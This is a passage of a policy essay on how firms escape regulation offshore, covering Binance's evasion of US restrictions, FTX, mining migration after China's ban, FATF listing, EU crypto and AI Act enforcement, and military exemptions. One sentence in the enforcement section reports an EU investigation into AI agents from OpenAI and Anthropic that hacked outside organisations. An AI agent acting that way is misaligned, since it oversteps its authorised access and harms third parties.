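Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in Shanghai in 2017. According to Courthouse News Service, the company left China before the government banned crypto exchanges that September, and its main servers were later in Tokyo. In March 2018 the Japanese regulator warned Binance for serving Japanese customers without registering, and the company announced a move to Malta. Two years later the Maltese regulator said it had never authorised Binance.

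Fortune (2023) reported that Zhao had long claimed Binance needed no headquarters because it was decentralised. It also reported that Binance's chief strategy officer had called the company Canadian before a spokesperson corrected him. The fullest account of Binance's structure is in the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), from a case brought by the CFTC, the American regulator of futures markets. It lists a company in the Cayman Islands and two Irish holding companies, which between them owned dozens of others. Zhao controlled all of them and lived in the United Arab Emirates. The order calls this a "maze" designed to obscure who owned the exchange and where it was.

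Binance needed American customers more than it needed a home country, because large American traders placed many of the orders that let everyone else trade quickly. In June 2019 Binance announced that it would stop serving Americans and set up a separate exchange for them. Yet monthly reports to Zhao showed that 19.9% of Binance's customers were in the United States in January 2020, and 17.8% in June.

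The CFTC's order describes how they stayed, though Binance neither admitted nor denied many of its findings:

- The "block" on American internet addresses was a pop-up window. A customer could click a button to declare that he wasn't American and carry on trading.
- Binance's website carried a beginner's guide to VPNs, services that hide a user's location, and hinted that they could unlock restricted sites.
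- Customers who withdrew less than two bitcoins a day did not have to prove who they were.
- Staff had written instructions for moving important American clients to new accounts under other names, with their bonuses and limits intact.
- On Zhao's orders, staff replaced "U.S." with "UNKWN" in parts of the customer database.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned and agreed to pay $50 million. According to the US Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, Binance admitted that for years people could open an account with only an email address. It also admitted that it matched orders automatically without checking where the two sides lived, which caused $898 million of trades between Americans and residents of Iran in violation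 of American sanctions.

Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from its American users between August 2017 and October 2022. Its $4.3 billion penalty was about 2.7 times that. A company expecting the same profit and penalty would gain on average if its chance of being caught was below 37% (1.6 ÷ 4.3). The incentive was stronger than this calculation implies, because the Americans' trading also helped Binance become the biggest exchange in the world, and the settlement let it keep operating. Zhao, however, lost his job and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, and Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance halts EU services after failed MiCA license* (2026) reports that he still owns around 90% of the company.

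### FTX in the Bahamas

American crypto entrepreneurs often warned that strict enforcement would drive them to more lenient jurisdictions. Schwartz (2023), in *As the crypto industry warns of offshoring, Binance represents the worst-case scenario*, names the Bahamas and Dubai as their usual examples and notes that bankers had made the same argument for years.

FTX, the second-largest crypto exchange, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Nassau, in the Bahamas, in September 2021. The Bahamian government had passed a law for crypto businesses the year before and welcomed the company. FTX's main company was incorporated in Antigua, and FTX ran a smaller, separate exchange for Americans.

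FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw money that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm use. A year later, a jury convicted him of fraud for stealing at least $10 billion from customers and investors, according to Quartz's *Largest crypto exchange Binance fined $4 billion, CEO pleads guilty*. He received a 25-year sentence.

While FTX was growing, the Bahamas benefited from its salaries, fees and building plans, but most of the people who could lose money lived elsewhere. A licensing state in that position has little reason to examine the accounts closely. The Bahamian regulator did freeze the local company's assets a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried had also deceived investors and lenders in the United States. Bahamian police arrested him in December 2022 at the request of the United States, and he was flown to New York nine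 days later. A country that wants to remain a respectable financial centre can't easily refuse such a request.

### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

An exchange can move by changing some contracts and servers. Bitcoin miners are less mobile because they need warehouses full of specialised computers and a lot of electricity. They compete to add new transactions to bitcoin's shared record, and the winners earn new bitcoins. China hosted about three quarters of the world's mining in 2019. In May and June 2021, its government ordered miners to stop, citing financial risks and energy use.

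Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the computing power used for mining from the IP addresses of miners' machines. They got the addresses from some of the pools in which miners combine their computing power.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
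| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021 and had recovered by the end of the year. Miners can ship containers of machines across an ocean in a few weeks, so they moved much faster than a steelmaker could.

The August figure of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. China's share was 22% in September, and nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many miners had stayed and routed their connections through other countries until they felt safe. Between April and January, China's share fell by a little more than half, and the rest either survived the ban or came back. The data company Hashrate Index estimated China's share at about 14% in October 2025. So even a powerful government did not fully suppress mining,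 although mining needs large buildings and shows up on electricity meters.

The United States gained 21 percentage points, more than any other country. Miners wanted cheap power, space and some confidence that the government wouldn't close them down, so weak regulation was only part of the attraction. Kazakhstan gained less, and lost some of that gain after its government cut off miners' power during shortages in the winter of 2021–22.

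The ban also seems to have made mining dirtier. Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated in 2022 that each unit of electricity used to mine bitcoin produced about 17% more carbon dioxide after miners left China, partly because they lost access to the country's seasonal hydropower. The ban may still have achieved China's own aims, but in climate terms it was a case of leakage.

### How the FATF puts pressure on governments

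Governments that want to trace criminals' money through foreign banks and exchanges need help from the countries where those firms are based. They work together mainly through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. Its 40 recommendations are the common standard against money laundering. Under them, governments should, for example, make laundering a crime and require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. With its regional partner bodies, the FATF covers 205 jurisdictions.

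The FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations. Officials from other countries study a country's laws, visit it, and rate it on each recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They separately rate how well the system works in practice. The process is much like an ICAO audit, and like ICAO, the FATF can't fine anyone.

The difference is that a country with a bad result can end up on one of two lists, which the FATF publishes and updates three times a year. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The "black list" has recently consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the FATF asks its members to take special precautions against them. Banks around the world read both lists because handling money from a listed country brings more paperwork and a greater risk of penalties at home.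 A bank may therefore charge more or end the relationship, even if no government orders it to.

Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing reduces the flow of money across a country's borders. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing. Matthew Collin and colleagues examined records of payments between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. An earlier study by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general fall in banking flows after listing.

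The 7.6% estimate is very large, and the FATF doesn't list countries at random. A corruption scandal or a weak government can both drive investors away and lead to a listing. Kida and Paetzold controlled for many country characteristics, but probably not for everything investors knew. The payments study is easier to believe, partly because its effect is smaller. Banks that want to avoid trouble also drop honest customers, and people in poor countries who rely on money from relatives abroad may pay more to receive it.

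There is more agreement that listing leads governments to change their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed governments made financing terrorism a crime sooner than comparable governments that were not listed. As in aviation, passing a law is easier than putting it into practice.

### Crypto rules on paper

The FATF extended its standard to crypto businesses in 2018 and 2019. The standard requires governments to license or register exchanges, supervise them, and impose the "Travel Rule". Under this rule, an exchange that sends crypto for a customer must pass the names of the sender and recipient to the receiving firm, as banks already do with wire transfers.

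FATF (2026) reports compliance ratings for 149 jurisdictions as of April 2026. One complied fully, 51 largely complied, 64 partially complied and 33 did not comply. The share that at least largely complied stayed at about a quarter from 2022 to 2024 and has since risen to about a third.

The FATF also surveys governments about what they have done. The percentages need some care because different numbers of governments answered each year.

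| Step that governments reported | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed the risks of crypto | 124 of 163 (76%) | 124 of 145 (86%) |
| Licensed or registered at least one firm | 76 of 117 (65%) | 76 of 130 (58%) |
| Passed a Travel Rule law | 85 of 117 (73%) | 91 of 109 (83%) |

The share of governments that had assessed the risks rose by ten points, although their number did not change. The share that had licensed a firm fell for the same reason. Only the Travel Rule figure clearly increased, by six governments. Nobody verified these answers, and outside evaluators were stricter, judging that only 48 of 149 jurisdictions had met or mostly met the requirement to assess the risks and act on them.

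Of the 91 governments with a Travel Rule law, 55 had not yet issued a finding or taken any action against a firm under it, partly because many of the laws are new. But the rule depends on the firms at both ends of a payment complying. If an exchange in a strict country sends names to a firm that keeps no records, the police learn little about where the money went next.

More governments are banning crypto businesses instead of licensing them. In the 2026 survey, 33 had full or partial bans. A ban looks strict and saves the cost of a licensing office, but the government still has to find the firms that ignore it. Evaluators rated only six of those 33 governments as largely compliant. Sixteen of the 21 governments with a full ban said they had acted against illegal firms, up from nine of 17 the year before.

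Offshore exchanges are the hardest to supervise. The FATF's standard only requires a country to license firms created or located there, although about a third of governments with licensing rules also cover some foreign firms. The FATF describes exchanges that tell customers to use VPNs and undercut licensed rivals with the money they save on compliance. Some pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at a licensed exchange, then pass their own clients' trades through those accounts. The licensed exchange unknowingly gives a foreign competitor access to the banking system.

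Some services have no obvious operator because they run as software on a public network. The FATF expects governments to regulate whoever controls such a service in practice. Of 142 governments, 132 had not identified any such service in their territory that fell under the rules, and two had licensed one.

### Europe's single licence

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) gives exchanges a stronger reason to accept supervision, because a licence from one member state lets a firm serve all 27. The danger of this mutual recognition is that firms will apply wherever the regulator is least demanding. In a 2025 review, the EU's securities authority, ESMA, found that Malta had licensed one exchange without fully resolving some important questions.

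Binance applied for a licence in Greece in January 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal, Reuters reported in June that the Greek regulator was preparing to refuse, and that Irish and Latvian officials shared its concerns about money laundering and the company's structure. Binance disputed this and withdrew the application on 24 June. The Greek regulator never issued a formal decision, although some later reports called the outcome a rejection. The transition period for unlicensed firms ended a week after the withdrawal, so Binance lost the right to operate in every EU country at the same time.

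Binance's customers fared differently depending on where they lived. Binance had registered local companies in France, Spain, Italy and Poland under older national rules. Users there received notices that their accounts would close on 31 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *Binance to close EU accounts as MiCA transition ends* (2026). Customers in countries without a local Binance company, such as Portugal, said they had not been contacted in the same way. Realtid's *Kryptojätten i ny kontrovers* reports that customers elsewhere in the EU were using Binance's company in Abu Dhabi.

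Binance cites an exemption called reverse solicitation, which lets a foreign firm serve Europeans who approach it entirely on their own initiative. ESMA told the Financial Times that the exemption was very narrow and that firms must not use it to get round the rules (The Straits Times, *EU questions Binance over continued operations despite wind-down order*, 2026). A firm has little need to solicit customers who already have its app, and it is difficult to prove who first approached whom. Binance says it follows the law and is still seeking a licence.

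ESMA cannot itself punish Binance. It told Euronews that enforcement was up to national authorities (*EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations*, 2026). Regulators could most easily act on the local registrations that Binance had once obtained to please them, so an exchange that had never registered anywhere in Europe would have given them less to close.

### Control over stablecoins

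Both criminals and ordinary traders increasingly use stablecoins, crypto tokens that a company promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The company has to hold reserves to keep that promise, and it can usually freeze tokens in a particular account. This gives regulators a means of control that they don't have with bitcoin.

The GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins in the United States, became law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. An issuer will need a licence, enough safe assets to redeem every token, and the technical ability to obey orders to freeze tokens. American exchanges will be able to offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if the Treasury finds the rules in the company's home country comparable and the company registers with an American regulator. Market access will therefore depend partly on a judgement about a foreign government,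 similar to the FAA's assessment of how foreign governments oversee their airlines.

MiCA's stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024. Tether, the largest issuer, chose not to apply for a European licence, and exchanges in the EU stopped offering trading in its main token by the end of March 2025. Tether announced a separate token for the United States that would meet the new US law, while its original token continues to circulate in the rest of the world. The producer's formula for car emissions would predict both the separate versions and the exit from one market when a product costs little to divide.

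Freezing can work quickly. The FATF gives the example of Huione, a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including the proceeds of online scams and at least $37 million that North Korean hackers stole. A stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in an account linked to the group. Huione responded by issuing its own dollar stablecoin and advertising that nobody could freeze it.

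That coin solved only part of Huione's problem, because most people still want to end up with ordinary money. In October 2025 the US Treasury barred American banks from keeping accounts for Huione and required them to take reasonable steps to keep its transactions out of the accounts they hold for other foreign banks. But the more people accept stablecoins for goods and services, the less often anyone needs to go through a bank. Two people who hold their own tokens can transfer them without using an exchange that could check their names. Of the 66 governments that rated such transfers for the FATF, 58 considered them high risk.

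### App stores and airports

Smartphone users mostly get their apps from Apple or Google, so governments can also intervene through the app stores. In December 2023 India's financial crime agency declared that nine foreign exchanges, including Binance, were operating illegally. Apple and Google removed their apps from the Indian stores within weeks, and internet providers blocked the websites. Binance registered in India the following year and paid a fine of about $2.25 million. The fine was trivial for Binance, so the loss of new Indian customers probably persuaded it to register. People who already had the app could often keep using it, and a government with a smaller market might have got less attention.

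Arresting executives has led to some of the largest settlements, but it has also been the least consistent method. In July 2006 American agents arrested David Carruthers, the British head of the betting company BetonSports, while he was changing planes in Dallas on his way to Costa Rica. He later went to prison. Isai Scheinberg, who founded PokerStars, avoided the 2011 charges for almost nine years, until the United States sought his extradition from Switzerland. He then flew to New York and pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to time served.

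Zhao could have held out longer because he lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Instead, he pleaded guilty in a Seattle courtroom as part of a deal designed to keep Binance operating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world’s largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023). He seems to have decided that the company's access to dollars and banks was worth the risk of prison.

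Other governments can use the same method with less restraint. In February 2024 Nigeria invited Binance to talks about the exchange's effect on the Nigerian currency, then detained two of the employees Binance sent. Neither man controlled the company, and Zhao was not in Nigeria. One of the two escaped the following month. The other, Tigran Gambaryan, an American who led Binance's work against financial crime, spent eight months in custody before Nigeria dropped the charges against him.

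## Exemptions for armed forces and national security

A company that supplies an army may be exempt from civil safety rules in its own country, whereas an online casino must operate from another country to escape its customers' laws.

### What the treaties leave out

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention (PacLII text) exempts state aircraft, meaning those "used in military, customs and police services". The definition depends on how an aircraft is used, so the same transport plane may be a civil aircraft when it carries commercial freight and a state aircraft when it carries troops.

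State aircraft still need another country's authorisation to fly over it or land there. When governments write rules for their own state aircraft, they must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". The article doesn't explain what due regard requires, so each air force largely decides for itself.

The main maritime safety treaty, SOLAS, exempts "ships of war and troopships" from its general rules, according to the text reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act* (1951). The exemption therefore extends beyond fighting ships to ones that, like ferries, can carry hundreds of people. The treaty's chapter on navigation also exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. But it encourages them to follow its rules "so far as reasonable and practicable", according to the British government's *SOLAS V on safety of navigation*. This is probably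 because a badly navigated warship can hit another ship, whereas a shortage of lifeboats mainly endangers its own crew.

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty drawn up through the International Atomic Energy Agency, covers only a "land-based civil nuclear power plant" and related facilities on the same site. It excludes submarine reactors and reactors that make weapons material. Even for civil plants, governments report on their own compliance and discuss one another's reports in confidence. Article 27 preserves their right to protect information relating to national security.

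Trade law has a broader exception. Under Article XXI of the GATT, a government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. It may also withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm those interests.

The words "which it considers" suggest that governments can judge their own cases. Russia took this view when Ukraine complained about restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In 2019 the WTO panel in that dispute became the first to rule on the exception. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) explain in *Separating the political from the economic* that the panel did not let governments decide alone whether the exception applies, which allows later panels to look for abuse. The case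 note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* reports that Russia still won. The panel accepted that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was an emergency.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, writes that governments used the security exception in world trade rules sparingly for more than seven decades but have recently justified many more restrictions on security grounds. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium didn't qualify because there was no emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which still couldn't hear cases.

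National security exemptions matter for conditional market access because they let a government shut out a foreign product as a security threat without showing that the product is unsafe. If the exporting country complains, the government can refuse to disclose its reasons.

### The exclusions in AI law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exemption doesn't cover systems that are also sold for civilian use.

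| Case | Whether the Act applies |
|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to armies | No |
| A company sells an image-recognition system to armies and factories | Yes, and the company must make sure it complies |
| An army uses a translation program sold to hospitals | Not to the army's use, but still to the civilian sales |
| An army lends its surveillance system to the police for ordinary crime | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |

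The last three answers come from the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't itself binding. The Act also excludes systems that aren't sold or put into service in the EU if their output is used there only for these purposes. The EU had little choice about exempting national security, because its founding treaties leave that to the member states.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, but the Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A developer that offers a model to European civilians should therefore have to meet those duties even if armies also buy it.

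The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3 puts national defence entirely outside the treaty but gives national security a qualified exemption. A government "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI to pick out suspects may therefore be exempt from the treaty's specific duties, but its government can't cite the treaty as permission to violate human rights.

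### Whether governments would accept anything else

The usual argument for these exemptions is that governments wouldn't sign the treaties without them. Inspections could also reveal secrets. An auditor who checked a fighter squadron's maintenance records would learn how many of its aircraft could fly on a given day. Some safety rules make fighting harder, since a warship that always broadcasts its position is easy to find.

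It is hard to test whether Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, which exempts military and other state aircraft, persuaded governments to join, because we can't know how the negotiations would have gone without it. However, an exemption doesn't always persuade a reluctant government to join. During the 1997 Kyoto climate negotiations, the United States won agreement that countries need not count emissions from multilateral military operations in their national totals, but it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

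Secrecy is a better reason for limiting what inspectors see than for avoiding inspection altogether. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, lets international inspectors enter military sites. The host government can cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, provided it makes a reasonable effort to show that it isn't hiding a violation. But this treaty bans a weapon that most governments had little desire to keep. They would probably be less willing to allow inspections of a technology they expect to win wars with.

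The main objection to exemptions is that they can exclude the most dangerous activities. In 1957, a fire at Windscale in Britain and an explosion near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union released large amounts of radioactive material. Both sites made plutonium for weapons. The nuclear safety convention didn't exist then, but its definition of a nuclear installation would have excluded both sites.

Governments can also claim military status for work that is essentially civil. France tried this when it sent the retired aircraft carrier Clemenceau, which contained a lot of asbestos, to India for scrapping. The government argued that a warship was not waste under European rules on exporting hazardous materials. In February 2006, France's highest administrative court suspended the export, and President Chirac ordered the ship home. The claim failed because campaigners could challenge the export in court,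 which would be much harder if the work were secret.

### Collisions and near misses

Military aircraft share the sky with airliners, so exempting them from safety rules can endanger civilians. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter on a training flight collided with a regional airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position. American rules required most aircraft there to do so, but allowed government aircraft to stop broadcasting on sensitive missions.

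The accident investigators put most of the blame for the crash on the FAA, a civil regulator, which had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on warnings. This exemption was not the main cause. Controllers could still see the helicopter on radar, and removing the exemption would have given the airliner's crew a better chance of early warning only if their aircraft had also had equipment to receive and display the broadcasts.

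Due regard matters more directly over the sea, where a military flight may have no controller responsible for it. In March 2014, a Russian reconnaissance plane came close to an SAS airliner south-east of Malmö. The Russian plane's transponder was off, so the airliner's collision warning system couldn't detect it. In December 2025, a JetBlue pilot reported that he had stopped climbing near Curaçao to avoid a US Air Force tanker, which he said also had its transponder off.

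Nobody was hurt in either near miss, because the airliners' pilots or controllers noticed the danger in time. These cases show that an air force can put civilians at risk while its government remains party to a treaty requiring due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. Reported cases can't establish how often this happens, because pilots can't report nearby aircraft they never notice.

### Armed forces that copied civil rules

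Armed forces don't always use their exemptions. Since 2008, military aviation authorities have met through the European Defence Agency, an EU body, to write common airworthiness requirements. They based these closely on the EU's civil rules and kept much of the numbering. EMAR 145, for example, is the military counterpart of Part 145, which covers organisations that maintain civil aircraft. The common requirements bind an air force only once its government adopts them.

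Saving money was an important motive for harmonizing military airworthiness rules, as it was for drug companies and ICH. When several countries buy the same military aircraft, separate approvals repeat much of the work, and one country's mechanics may not be allowed to repair another's aircraft. Common requirements make mutual recognition easier. Airbus also obtained a civil certificate from EASA in 2013 for the A400M, a military transport bought by several European countries.

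In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found in 2009 that the assessment meant to identify such dangers was full of errors. Britain's Ministry of Defence responded in 2010 by creating a separate Military Aviation Authority. It is still part of the ministry, so it is less independent than a civil regulator, but it doesn't run the squadrons whose aircraft it checks.

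NATO's Naval Ship Code sets safety goals that broadly correspond to those of SOLAS but lets navies meet them in ways that suit warships. Classification societies also inspect many naval vessels.

These cases weaken the claim that civil safety standards are incompatible with military work. In each, though, the armed forces adopted the standards for their own reasons, either to protect their crews or to share spare parts and repairs with allies. They have less reason to adopt them when the risk is to outsiders or when a safety rule would help a rival get ahead.

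### One model for civilians and soldiers

A government can exempt fighter jets from safety rules without changing the rules for airliners, because they are different machines. But AI developers can sell much the same model to civilians and soldiers. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which also have large civilian businesses.

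This overlap could make the exemption less harmful. If a civil law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, the army benefits from those tests when it buys the same model. Like the producers in the section on large markets, a developer would usually make one product for all its customers, because training a second frontier model just to avoid civil rules would be very expensive.

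Altering a finished model is much cheaper than training a separate one. A developer can give the civilian version strong restrictions on tasks such as helping with cyberattacks, then remove some of them for a security agency. A rule about the original training would therefore be harder to avoid than a rule about how the model responds to users. The exempt version could also cause harm outside the armed forces if someone stole it or it behaved in ways its users hadn't intended.

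A developer might also build a model for a security agency first and decide later whether to offer it to civilians. The company's stated purpose would then partly determine whether civil rules covered the model's development. The EU Act would apply if the model were later released to civilians, but that would be too late to prevent an accident during its secret development.

When the law exempts military use, the supplier's contract may be the main remaining limit. In early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a safety law because the customer can look for another supplier.

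Governments are also reluctant to slow down companies they regard as strategic assets. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this has a reason to keep foreign inspectors away from all of its leading developers' work, including civilian work. Aviation has less of this problem, because an audit of pilot licensing reveals little about an air force.

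### What Bessent said about the Shenzhen meeting

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He said AI should not be allowed to carry out major military actions autonomously, and that the agreement wouldn't affect competition between the two countries.

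Bessent was in a position to know, because he leads the American side of relations with China and helped set up the two countries' dialogue on AI, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* explains. He also had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

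The Chinese account is more general. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. They don't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi had used similar words at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), so the phrase about human control isn't evidence that he accepted something new in Shenzhen. It doesn't contradict Bessent either.

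In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this earlier pledge, and the Chinese government's summary repeated it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. The understanding that Bessent described would cover many more military decisions, but only the US government has described it.

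Its meaning is also unclear. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal safeguards were a good thing, but that they "didn't get into definitions". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. If a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and one officer has ten hours to review them, a human is still involved in every decision but has 36 seconds for each target.

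Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. Neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Requiring human involvement is a rule about how decisions are made, and the other side can't tell from a missile strike whether a person approved it. To check, it would need the attacker's command records, which neither army is likely to hand over.

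## Whether access to large markets binds AI developers

A company that offers an AI model to Europeans has to follow the European Union's AI Act even if all its staff and computers are in California or Beijing. In Lancieri's model of AI regulation, when a local rule drives firms to regulatory arbitrage, the government can either tolerate some evasion or extend the rule across borders. The EU applied the AI Act across borders from the start.

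The Act therefore binds foreign and domestic sellers alike, as a limit on car exhaust does. Like carmakers, developers can comply everywhere, make two versions, or leave the strict market.

### What the EU asks of developers

General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Every developer that sells such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

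Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these developers must address, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must test the model, partly by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The news site Arab48 (2026) notes that open-weight models in this group are not exempt.

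These duties have applied since August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on sale. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

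### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also remove a model from the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

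So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. More than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data had to supply them and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

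In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes another round of questions in November about the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since. The Commission had not announced a finding of breach or a fine by then.

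The EU may struggle to check what developers tell it. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to learn to verify claims about compute and test results. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years even about exhaust gas, which is easy to measure.

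The Commission also has to be willing to use its powers against American companies. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". He would probably react more strongly if the Commission recalled an American company's best model.

### Models that reached Europe late

If developers preferred to leave Europe, the EU's rules would have little influence on them. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%.

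GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reasons releases were held back from the EU and the UK. It counted 68 cases, apparently treating a release held back from both markets as two, and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. The UK's data protection law is much like the EU's, and GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because it enforced its law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had held back any release.

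Some of the delays were short or partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, but European programmers could build on the model from the first day. OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, more than a month after its release elsewhere (Fortune, 2025). Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

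So the big developers have not abandoned Europe, but the study provides little evidence about the effect of the AI Act itself. The Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. GovAI's judgements about causes are tentative, and the report has not been through formal peer review. The report can show that developers rarely leave Europe, but it doesn't record whether they made their models safer for everyone else, so it can't show that they apply European rules worldwide.

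### Signs of influence abroad

Another study gives limited evidence that access to the EU market binds companies based elsewhere. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, analysed disclosures by 2,973 companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% of them had a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those mentioned the AI Act, which works out at about 205 companies. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample.

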